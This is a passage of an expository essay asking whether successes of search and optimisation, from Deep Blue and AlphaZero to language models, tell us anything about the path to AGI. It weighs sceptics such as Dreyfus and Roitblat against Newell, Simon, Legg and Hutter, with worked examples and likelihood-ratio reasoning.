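# Do search, optimisation and clustering tell us anything about the path to artificial general intelligence?

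## Search, optimisation, clustering and what counts as evidence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do, or learn to do, roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. For most of the history of computing, AI systems were narrow, meaning that each worked on one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or recognising faces. In the 2020s developers began to train large models on very broad data, and a single such model, like the one behind a chatbot, can now translate, write programs and answer questions about law. Researchers and philosophers disagree about how much anyone can infer about the path to AGI from either kind of success.

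One argument is that search and optimisation tell us very little about the path to artificial general intelligence. Chess programs, Go programs and language models all work by search and mathematical optimisation, which find good answers to problems that somebody has already specified. General intelligence has to cope with problems that nobody has specified, so the success of these techniques is no sign that it is near. William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, makes a version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence's Homunculus Problem*. He imagines a library that holds every well-defined search together with the algorithm that solves it. The library would include programs for chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, but Dembski holds that it would still not be intelligent, because each algorithm is specially adapted to its problem, often with an inordinate amount of human work.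 A forum comment, *For its performances, current AI can pick up to 2 of 3*, applies a similar argument to language models, describing them as superhumanly fast at a form of search that reflects little general understanding.

Judging the argument takes some idea of what the techniques involve. Each of them fits into an example small enough to work by hand.

### Three techniques in miniature

Search means finding a good option by generating candidates and comparing them. In a two-move game, for example, the player goes left or right, and the opponent then picks one of two replies. After left, the replies leave the player with 3 points or 5; after right, with 1 point or 9. An opponent who wants to keep the player's score down will choose the 3 or the 1, so the player goes left. Working backwards from the end of the game in this way is called the minimax rule. Once a program has established that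 left guarantees 3 and has found the reply worth 1 on the right, it can skip the other right-hand reply, a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning.

Chess has too many continuations for any program to follow them all to the end, so a program stops after some number of moves and estimates who is winning. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a leading chess program, made this estimate at the time. The program added up features that people had devised, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a carefully tuned weight. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a very similar design.

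Optimisation means adjusting numbers step by step so that a chosen measure improves. Suppose a model has a single adjustable number, x, and its error is (x − 3)². The slope of the error is 2(x − 3). Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, moves x downhill by some fraction of the slope, here a quarter. Starting from x = 0, the slope is −6 and x moves to 1.5. There the slope is −3 and x moves to 2.25. The third step brings it to 2.625. The error falls from 9 to 2.25, then to about 0.56 and 0.14. A large neural network has billions of adjustable numbers, and its error depends on all of them together, but each training step has the same form.

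Clustering means sorting unlabelled data into groups whose members resemble one another. The k-means method assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. For example, suppose it has to split the six points 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 into two groups, starting with badly placed centres at 1 and 2. The first group gets only the point 1, and the second gets the other five, whose average is 7.6. Once the second centre moves to 7.6, the points 2 and 3 switch to the first group. The centres then move to 2 and 11, and the method stops. The sum of squared distances from the points to their nearest centres has fallen from 246 to 4.

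As the last figure suggests, k-means is itself a kind of optimisation, and gradient descent is in a loose sense a search through possible settings of a model. The categories overlap so much that "only search and optimisation" covers nearly everything in the field. Dembski's point about human work also applies to all three examples, since somebody had to supply the points at the end of the game, the error formula, and the number of groups. The squared distances alone cannot be used to choose the number of groups, because adding groups always lowers the best achievable total, which reaches zero when every data point has its own group.

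### How a network can guide a search

Hand-built evaluation took more expert labour than any other part of chess programming, and it turned out to be replaceable. AlphaZero, which Silver and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, started with the rules of a game and a neural network with random settings. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each legal move and a value between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) describes the probabilities as a weighting of the moves at a "first glance".

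Both outputs guide a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many short simulations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves with a high probability, a high average value so far and few previous visits. In a simplified version of the rule, a move's score is its average value so far (zero if untried) plus its probability divided by one more than its number of visits. Suppose there are three moves, A, B and C, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

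| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Network's value for the position reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.10 | B, one move deeper | +0.3 |
| Afterwards | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 | | |

The program plays B, the move with the most visits, although the network initially favoured A. It never visited C. (In the full rule, the bonus for rarely visited moves grows with the total number of simulations, so the search would eventually visit C.) *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) stresses that without the move probabilities, the search would waste time on legal but weak moves. AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, and lost none of their 100 games.

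Training runs in the opposite direction, from the search back to the network. AlphaZero plays against itself, and gradient descent adjusts the network's settings θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the actual result of the game and v is the network's estimate of it. The vector π holds the share of the search's visits that went to each move, and p holds the network's own probabilities. The last term discourages extreme parameter values. The network therefore learns to predict, without searching, what the search needed many simulations to find, and the next search starts from better predictions. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) attributes the continuing improvement to the use of search in each new game, which makes it slightly better than the games the network last trained on.

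After enough training of this kind, a network can partly do without search when it plays. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) examines BT4, a network that an open-source project trained using AlphaZero's approach. BT4 plays at grandmaster level without search, using only the move probabilities from a single pass through the network. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) reports a similar result for a network that learned from Stockfish's evaluations without self-play. It reached grandmaster level against people online but did not quite match Stockfish. "It is only search" is a fair description of where these systems' training data came from, but not of how the finished networks pick a move.

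### Method, objective and trained system

That last distinction matters well beyond chess. A method is the procedure developers use to build a system, an objective is the measure the procedure improves, and the trained system is the result. Each can be narrow or general without the others being so.

| System | Method | Objective | Resulting system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | Alpha-beta search with evaluation built by experts | Win at chess | Plays chess |
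| AlphaZero | Self-play, tree search and gradient descent | Predict the game's result and the search's choice of move | Plays the one game it trained on |
| Large language model | Gradient descent on very broad text | Predict the next piece of text | Handles a wide range of tasks in language and code |

People who seem to contradict one another about AlphaZero are often talking about different things, some about its algorithm and others about the trained programs. Silver and colleagues rightly call the algorithm general-purpose, because they used the same algorithm and network design, and nearly the same settings, for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). But they trained a separate copy for each game, and the chess copy cannot play Go. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) are therefore also right to classify AlphaZero as "Superhuman Narrow AI", alongside Stockfish, in *Levels of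 AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*.

The formula above supports the same point. Its middle term, −π·log p, penalises the network for giving low probability to the moves that the search preferred. Language models are trained with a term of the same form, which penalises low probability for the actual next word, so the breadth of the result must come from something else. The obvious candidate is the data. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) reports a small, relevant experiment that continued the training of GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on chess games written as text. The model had been built for general prose, but it began to produce plausible chess moves when the data became narrow, while the kind of network and the form of the objective stayed the same.

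Dembski's library therefore fits some cases better than others. "Specially adapted algorithm" is accurate for Deep Blue. For AlphaZero, much of the adaptation is in the trained network, which no human wrote, and the algorithm needs little change from one game to another. A defender of the argument can reply that people still supplied the rules and the definition of winning, and that most problems outside games come with neither. Because that reply is about objectives, pointing out that gradient descent is general does not answer it.

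### What would count as general

Disagreement about the goal makes all this harder. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, coined it again independently in 2001. Researchers still don't agree on what it means. In 2023, a team of researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the two sides of the debate disagreed about whether what the model had done counted, though they largely agreed on what it had done.

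*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful way to sort definitions of artificial general intelligence. Some are based on what a system can do, others on what it can learn to do. They also differ in scope, covering anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do.

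Among the "can do" definitions, OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as matching the breadth and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured across ten areas worth ten points each, including mathematics, reasoning and memory. Among the "can learn" definitions, the AI researcher Murray Shanahan describes AGI as a system that is not specialised for particular tasks but can learn as broad a range of them as a person can. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

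This choice affects how we judge particular results. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4, from 2023, a score of 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, a score of 57%, so by their measure of breadth, the score about doubled in two years. Yet both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to take in new information and keep it. That zero may matter more than the total to someone who thinks general intelligence is the ability to keep acquiring skills. The score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 points to 7, which complicates that reading a little, since much of what a learner needs is the ability to cope with unfamiliar problems.

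AlphaZero's results are also mixed, but in a different way. The copy trained on chess went from random play to a level above Stockfish's in four hours. This was no gain in breadth, since chess programs already existed. Its speed of learning was remarkable in hours but unimpressive in amount of practice, because 5,000 specialised processors were generating games throughout. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer learning-based definitions partly because these have an obvious yardstick, the speed of adaptation, whereas a "can do" definition needs an ever-growing list of tests. That yardstick is less obvious than they suggest, because someone still has to decide which new tasks to set and whether to count hours, examples or computation.

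Researchers can disagree about whether even a broad system counts as general AI. In 2023, Morris and colleagues classed that year's chatbots as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level of general AI on their scale. Goertzel (2023) argued in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that such models were narrow AI with an unusually wide scope, because they covered tasks with examples on the internet but did not generalise far beyond them.

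Several of these definitions, including those of Morris and colleagues and, after them, Burnell and colleagues, are based on what a system accomplishes and deliberately leave out how. Under such a definition, running on search and optimisation cannot disqualify a system. The opening argument can still be right, but only as a claim about evidence, namely that we would expect to see the successes so far whether or not the methods lead to AGI.

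### When an observation is evidence

There is a standard way to make such a claim precise. An observation E favours one hypothesis over another to the extent that the first made it more probable than the second did. The measure is the likelihood ratio,

P(E given H₁) / P(E given H₂)

The entry *likelihood ratio* on the forum LessWrong illustrates the concept with a murder. If Professor Plum were the killer, there is a 25% chance that he would have used poison. If Mrs White were the killer, the chance is 5%. Finding that the victim was poisoned therefore supports Plum over White by a factor of five. This doesn't mean that Plum probably did it, because the ratio multiplies whatever odds a person started with. People can therefore agree on the strength of the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion. Someone who had thought White four times as likely as Plum should now favour Plum by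 5 to 4, while someone who had put the odds at 100 to 1 for White should still favour her by 20 to 1.

Deep Blue's victory illustrates the likelihood ratio. TechTalks' *The science of (artificial) intelligence* (2023) mocks the argument that a program needs general intelligence to beat a chess master, that Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and that Deep Blue therefore had general intelligence. The argument is valid but its first premise is false, though TechTalks treats the mistake as a fallacy of form. In the 1970s many people thought that chess required the whole range of human reasoning. Someone who believed this might have given a generally intelligent program a 90% chance of beating the champion and any other program a 5% chance, to use illustrative numbers, which is a ratio of 18. Once it was clear that fast search with a hand-tuned evaluation could beat the champion, the 5% should have risen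 to about 90% too. The ratio would then be about one, and the win would not be evidence of general intelligence.

The dispute about paths to AGI is about methods rather than a single machine, but the same test applies. If people on both sides expected a result, it cannot decide between their views, however impressive it is. Results also cannot simply be added up. After AlphaZero mastered chess, its success at shogi was less surprising on any view, so the two together are weaker evidence than two independent successes would be.

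The test has limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic* notes that people do not always agree on the likelihoods, and nobody can calculate them for a claim as loose as "scaling leads to AGI". Some statisticians and philosophers reject the whole approach; *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt* (2014) is one example. A common objection is that, after an event, anybody can invent a hypothesis under which it was certain to happen. In a field where opinions shift with every new model, that is a good reason to give most weight to predictions made beforehand.

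There are four competing views. Sceptics argue that search and optimisation are about equally likely to succeed on well-specified problems whether or not they lead to general intelligence, so their success is weak evidence about the path. Advocates of scale think search and learning will produce general intelligence, given enough computation and data. Others accept these methods as part of the path but think one fundamental idea is still missing. Some expect general intelligence to need many different mechanisms working together, several of which nobody has yet built.

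## The view that narrow successes say little about general intelligence

Sceptics about the path to AGI hold that much of intelligence lies in specifying problems, and that machines have usually come in after people had already done so. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Search and optimisation succeed where people have already fixed the problem, the options and the measure of success.
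2. General intelligence includes the ability to do that fixing.
3. Getting better at working inside a fixed problem brings that ability no closer.
4. Therefore success inside a fixed problem is not a step towards general intelligence.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 2. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021), a report on a Santa Fe Institute workshop, quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of intelligence as the capacity to "know what to do when you don't know what to do". Dennett meant choosing wisely among possible approaches when no single one will always work. Premise 1 was plainly true of the AI programs of the 1950s and 1960s. Most of the disagreement is about premise 3, which sceptics have more often illustrated with examples than supported with arguments.

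### Dreyfus and the early programs

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, made an early and detailed version of this case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), written for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. He found the same pattern in one branch of AI after another: quick success on easy tasks, followed by confident forecasts and then very little further progress.

One of Dreyfus's cases was the Logic Theorist, a program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote to prove theorems by trial and error, using heuristics (rules of thumb) to decide what to try next. In 1957 it proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. The logician Hao Wang then wrote a program that proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. Dreyfus concluded that these theorems belonged to a class of problems simple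 enough for plain calculation, and that the Logic Theorist's success therefore revealed little about how people solve harder ones.

In 1957 Simon forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Newell, Shaw and Simon reported in 1958 that their chess program was good in the opening, though they had not finished debugging it. In October 1960 the program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Five government agencies spent about $16 million on machine translation in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary. According to Dreyfus, the main result was a better understanding of how complicated syntax and meaning are.

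Dreyfus explained the pattern using Simon's own records of people thinking aloud. One chess player first said he noticed an undefended rook, then worked through the consequences of pushing a pawn, move by move. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and agreed that a computer could do it. He called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and thought it was a different process. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers well under 100 positions before a move, which is too few for the player to have found the rook by checking everything on the board.

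Simon's group supposed that the player had searched unconsciously. Dreyfus thought this raised more problems than it solved. He asked why unconscious search, if it is fast and accurate, doesn't continue until it finds the best move. If it is poor, he asked what the player gains by switching to a slow, conscious version of the same process. He suggested that the player takes in the whole board at the margin of attention, and that this makes some areas look promising before any search starts. He thought digital computers could not do this.

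Dreyfus's distinction has held up better than his conclusion. AlphaZero runs on digital computers, and its network also picks out a few promising moves before the search examines them, which is roughly the role Dreyfus gave to zeroing in. The network may not do this the way a person does, but Dreyfus had predicted that chess programs would fail because they could not zero in.

Dreyfus's best evidence for premise 1 came from a program that made plans. The program used twelve operations for transforming logical expressions. Newell, Shaw and Simon labelled eight of them essential, because they made large changes, and four inessential. The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored inessential differences, then used the solution as a plan for the full one. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had sorted the operations before the program ran. That was the part that took insight,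 and he thought nobody knew how a machine could do it. He then divided intelligent activity into four classes and put everyday language and other open-ended activities entirely beyond digital computers.

### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher at MIT, wrote a long and angry answer, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (Papert, 1968). He accused Dreyfus of relying on out-of-date programs and misunderstanding the ones he discussed. Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Papert arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt, also at MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly.

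Dreyfus replied that he had been stating a fact about 1965, not making a prediction. Papert thought Dreyfus was in trouble whether or not he counted Greenblatt's program as significant progress. If he dismissed it because it was no world champion, he was only denying that machines would be superhuman. If he accepted it as significant, his way of locating the limits of computers had failed, and he had no grounds for trusting it elsewhere.

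Papert's more general complaint was that Dreyfus asked yes-or-no questions about matters of degree. Dreyfus had put checkers (draughts) in a class that computers could handle and chess in one that they mostly could not, partly because a program could explore all possibilities in checkers "to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Read literally, this is far off, because even five options a turn would give 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion, over twenty moves. Papert calculated that a game would take centuries. He put the average number of legal moves at about 7 in checkers and 30 in chess, which makes chess harder to search but hardly a different kind of problem. On those figures, the computation needed to look six moves ahead in chess (30⁶, or about 730 million sequences) would be enough to look between ten and eleven moves ahead in checkers.

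He also objected that Dreyfus ignored the size of the machines. If the early programs had exhausted what their computers could do, he asked whether a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity would do better. He also questioned why Dreyfus read so much into small experiments, each of which took less programming effort than creating a new programming language.

Deep Blue settled the question about size for chess when it beat Kasparov by evaluating 200 million positions a second. But its win counts against Dreyfus's forecast more than against the argument in the numbered list. Deep Blue's designers gave it the problem, the options and most of its standards for judging a position, so its success is what premise 1 would lead us to expect. Papert showed that Dreyfus had drawn the boundary in the wrong place and could not have located it from his evidence, but he did not show that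 skill inside a fixed problem leads to skill at framing one.

### The first-step fallacy

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher and logician, came to have similar doubts. He organised the first international conference on machine translation in 1952 but later lost faith in the project. Bar-Hillel (1960) explained why using the sentence "The box was in the pen", from a short story about a boy who finds his toy box. An English speaker knows that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, because people know far too many facts of this kind for anyone to supply them all to a machine. Margaret Masterman (1959), replying to an earlier version, said that the "demonstration" was almost self-refuting, because English speakers did not understand the test sentence either.

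That reply was weak, but the claim failed for a different reason. By 2021 even the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, a prominent sceptic, counted translation between hundreds of languages among the things that had turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Bar-Hillel had allowed for this in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, where he wrote that machines would never translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". Modern systems learn from enormous amounts of text, and nobody had to write out the facts about boxes and pens.

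Bar-Hillel's more lasting contribution was a general warning about what he called the fallacy of the first step. Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023) reports his reasoning that the step from being unable to do something to doing it badly is usually much shorter than the step from doing it badly to doing it well. People who see a machine do something new, even badly, tend to assume that it will eventually do it well. At a symposium in 1967, he gave the example of a computer that plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well but may still be unable to play the rest.

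Papert had told the same symposium about the strength of Greenblatt's program the day before Bar-Hillel spoke, and Bar-Hillel conceded in his talk that he seemed to have been wrong. He soon tested the example by playing the program himself at MIT. It made standard opening moves within a second or so each. At his tenth move, Bar-Hillel deliberately chose one that no expert would recommend. The program took a minute and a half to reply and blundered so badly that he was clearly going to win. Until then it had been relying on moves that people had already worked out. The game illustrates the fallacy well, but the later history of chess gives the charge of fallacy less support, because programmers kept improving that kind of program and thirty years later one beat the world champion.

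Dreyfus took up Bar-Hillel's term and returned to it in 2012. He observed that talk of a first step assumes there is a last one. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his definition of the mistake as picturing AI research as "inching along a continuum" towards its goal, with even the most trivial improvement bringing it closer. She also quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

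The analogy assumes what premise 3 is meant to establish. We know that climbing trees does not lead to the moon because we know how far away the moon is and what it takes to get there, but nobody has comparable knowledge about general intelligence. In 1965 Dreyfus had put the matter more carefully, asking whether AI was on a continuum where progress became increasingly hard or faced a gap that more work of the same kind could not cross. He thought the stagnation of the early 1960s pointed to a gap, but a difficult stretch of a continuum would have looked much the same.

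Mitchell's own version is more modest. As Millhouse and colleagues summarise it, she claims that narrow and general intelligence *may* differ significantly and that advances in one *may* not apply to the other. She lists the belief that they lie on one continuum as the first of four fallacies about AI, and cites people who described Deep Blue, IBM's quiz-playing Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps towards more general AI. She doubts this belief because neural networks often learn shortcuts, which are statistical associations in the training data that give correct answers for the wrong reasons and then fail in unfamiliar situations.

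By 2026 Mitchell's emphasis had moved towards measurement. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she describes AI as a form of "alien intelligence" and argues that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition. She recommends adapting the methods psychologists use on babies and animals. One cautionary example is a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious cues from its questioners. If she is right, the uncertainty affects optimists and sceptics alike, because inadequate tests cannot establish whether a system has a general ability or lacks one.

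### How much do people still supply?

*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) applies the argument to language models. Roitblat lists 17 things that people contribute to a model's problem solving, including the training data, the number and type of layers, the training task, the choice of problems and the prompt. He lists only one contribution from the machine, adjusting parameters by gradient descent. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt" and argues that a generally intelligent system would have to remove it by creating its own representations and its own standards of success.

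The list mixes the design of the system with the framing of the task. The number of layers is part of how somebody built the system, and people don't choose the wiring of their own brains either. The choice of problem and the wording of the prompt do bear on who framed the task. Roitblat gives a good example of how much the wording can matter. Goh and colleagues (2024) compared a language model's "standalone" performance at medical diagnosis with that of physicians, some of whom could use the model. The researchers had spent considerable time refining the prompt for the standalone model, while the physicians wrote theirs in a few minutes, so Roitblat concludes that the study really compared prompts.

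Another of his cases shows how researchers can simplify a hard problem before a machine attempts it. A Bongard problem presents two sets of six drawings, and the solver has to say what all the drawings in one set share and all those in the other lack. Almost any visual idea could be the answer. In 2018 a researcher named Kharagorgiev trained a neural network on a million images made from 24 basic shapes, then had it decide which of two new drawings belonged with a given group. It did passably well, but choosing between two drawings is much easier than coming up with the rule, which the network didn't have to do.

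Roitblat also argues that some problems need an insight that no step-by-step procedure provides. One example is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. Trying arrangements one at a time could take a very long time. The insight is that every domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners were the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. No arrangement can work, and the same reasoning settles the question for boards of any size. Roitblat accepts that language models can repeat this solution, since it is all over the web, but says they cannot solve insight problems that have no known answer.

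That prediction soon failed. By 2026 AI systems had settled open problems in mathematics that had no existing solution to copy. People had still chosen and stated many of those problems, so a sceptic can still claim that machines cannot find the right question. But this is a weaker claim than the original, because in the chessboard puzzle the question was given from the start and the insight lay in seeing it differently.

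In *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the computer scientist Erik Larson argues that AI lacks abduction, the type of inference that produces a plausible explanation. A mechanic who hears a knocking engine and suspects a worn bearing is reasoning by abduction. Larson argues that AI has methods for deduction, which applies rules to cases, and induction, which generalises from cases, but that no combination of the two amounts to abduction and nobody knows how to program it. He may be right that nobody could write such a program by hand, but AlphaZero learned to judge chess positions through training, so this doesn't settle what a trained system can do.

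The failures of AI programs are a different kind of evidence for this view. Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that neural networks are a poor basis for AGI, which he expects to be adaptable and creative, with common sense and a long-term memory. One of his examples is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, which beat top players after the equivalent of 200 years of practice. At first it could play only one of the game's three races (types of army), and only on maps it knew. A person who switches races plays badly for a while, and even a weak player can handle a new map, but AlphaStar could not cope with either change.

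This is a fair description of AlphaStar but much weaker evidence about neural networks in general, because Sublime's own family tree of AI systems puts AlphaStar on the same branch as large language models, which are far broader. Anyone who thinks one narrow success is little evidence of where a method leads should not give much more weight to one narrow failure.

*LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* (2026), by the sociologist of science Harry Collins, gives perhaps the clearest account of where the boundary lies. Collins distinguishes closed spaces, where the data are clean or the rules are fixed, from work that involves deciding what counts as data. In the 1980s people claimed that the program BACON had rediscovered Kepler's laws of planetary motion. Collins replies that BACON found a pattern in figures that already fitted the laws, whereas Kepler had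 to separate the pattern from the noise, and other astronomers had to agree that he had. Collins thinks this sort of judgement belongs to communities more than to individual brains, and that a machine would have to take part in a scientific community to acquire it.

Unlike Dreyfus, Collins expects machines to do extremely well in closed spaces. He accepts that they can make discoveries there that people could not, as in mathematics and the prediction of protein structures, so such successes are consistent with his view. However, "closed" could become a label for whatever machines have just managed to do. Before the 2020s, few people would have described ordinary conversation as a closed space, yet Collins calls the fluency of language models stunning.

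### Weak evidence or none?

Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus were right that early success does not guarantee reaching the goal, but it may still be evidence of progress. Papert came close to this objection when he wrote that Dreyfus had given no reason to call researchers deluded for treating limited successes as indications of how to go forward. Anthony Oettinger, a computer scientist much friendlier to Dreyfus, wrote in his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that new evidence from AI itself might some day corroborate or destroy either side's position.

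Roitblat's treatment of tests has the same problem. He says that inferring general intelligence from a correct answer is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, just as we can't deduce from missing cookies who took them. The inference is deductively invalid, but missing cookies can still shift the odds between suspects, as the poison did for Professor Plum and Mrs White.

Dreyfus's position has a further difficulty because he treated failures as evidence, calling the stagnation of AI a "crucial experiment" against the assumption that all thinking consists of discrete steps. If failing at a task counts against a hypothesis, succeeding at it must count in its favour, because the probabilities of success and failure add up to one.

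Successes and failures need not count equally as evidence, though. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strong chess program was 95% likely to appear by a certain date if search leads to general intelligence, and 80% likely if it does not. Its appearance favours the first hypothesis by 95 to 80, a factor of about 1.2. Its failure to appear would have favoured the second by 20 to 5, a factor of four. A sceptic can therefore consistently treat a failure as much stronger evidence than a success. The same calculation applies to Papert's point about small experiments. If one programmer with a slow computer was 90% likely to fail on either hypothesis, the failure would not have favoured either one.

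The argument survives in a weaker form. Success at a task that people have framed is weak evidence of an ability to frame tasks, and the more of the framing they did, the weaker the evidence. Deep Blue's success is therefore very weak evidence, and AlphaZero's is somewhat stronger. A general-purpose model's success is stronger still when the model gets a loosely worded request and has to work out what would satisfy it. The stronger claim, that such successes are no step at all towards general intelligence, depends on premise 3, which nobody has established. Sceptics who named specific tasks as beyond machines have had to withdraw translation, expert chess and unsolved mathematical problems in turn.

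To avoid the same fate, a sceptic has to say what would make a task open before the result comes in. Roitblat and Collins between them suggest asking who chose the problem, who supplied the options, and who decided what counts as data and what counts as a solution. The more of these things the machine did itself, the less a sceptic can discount its success.

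## The view that search and learning, scaled up, lead to general intelligence

Advocates of scale reject the sceptics' premise 3. They think search and learning, given a general method and enough computation, can produce the ability to frame problems without anyone having to understand that ability first. Some of their arguments are about what search could do in principle. Others rest on what happened as computers became cheaper, or on the fact that evolution produced people.

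### Intelligence as heuristic search

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose early programs Dreyfus had attacked, stated the view in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1976). They proposed that a physical system that can store and transform symbols, as a computer does, can be generally intelligent if it is large enough and suitably organised. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that such a system solves problems by generating symbol structures and modifying them step by step until one of them is a solution.

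For Newell and Simon, stating a problem means supplying a generator of possible solutions and a test that recognises a correct one. A solution to the equation 5x + 2 = 3x + 10 is easy to test by putting in a number and comparing the two sides. A crude generator would try numbers one after another. A better one compares the equation with the form of the answer, "x = something", and removes the differences. Subtracting 3x from both sides gives 2x + 2 = 10, subtracting 2 gives 2x = 8, and halving gives x = 4. Newell and Simon still counted this as search, although it never makes a wrong step. They concluded that the amount of searching does not measure intelligence, because an intelligent system uses the structure of a problem to avoid most of the search.

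They also discussed the domino puzzle that Roitblat later used as an example of insight. They suggested that noticing the colours of the squares may only move the search from possible arrangements of the dominoes to possible ways of representing the problem. If so, framing a problem is itself a search. This was a conjecture in 1976, and they admitted that the discovery of representations was largely unexplored.

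Their judgement of chess was about half right. They thought brute-force search was a much less promising route to good chess than it had once seemed. Master-level play seemed to depend instead on recognising about 50,000 patterns. Deep Blue's win counts against that judgement, while AlphaZero's learned patterns and much smaller search fit it better.

### Universal intelligence and AIXI

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter took a more mathematical route in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework an agent sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and a reward, which is a number indicating how well it is doing. The agent's universal intelligence is

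Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent, which can be any rule that chooses an action given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ), the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight.

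Some weighting is unavoidable because there are infinitely many environments, and Legg and Hutter based theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but its next value is 58. The correct answer on intelligence tests is 10, and Legg and Hutter took this as a sign that we already regard a preference for simplicity as part of intelligence.

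The definition gives specialists low scores. Suppose, with invented numbers, that chess takes 20 bits to describe and that a chess program earns the full reward in chess and none in any other environment. Its score is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. A simple learner that earns a tenth of the reward in a single 5-bit environment scores about 3,300 times as much. Legg and Hutter therefore ranked Deep Blue below an agent that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

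The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had devised earlier. AIXI takes every program that could describe its environment, drops those that conflict with its experience, and weights the rest by simplicity. Programs that give only probabilities gain or lose weight according to how well they predicted. AIXI then considers every course of action, works backwards from the end, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. This is expectimax search, which works like minimax but averages over the environment's possible responses.

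For example, suppose two programs still fit the agent's experience, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which makes the shorter one 80% likely. Going left earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct and 0 if the longer one is, while going right earns 0.7 in either case. The expected reward is therefore 0.8 for left and 0.7 for right, so an agent looking one step ahead goes left. If it then gets nothing, it drops the shorter program and goes right from then on.

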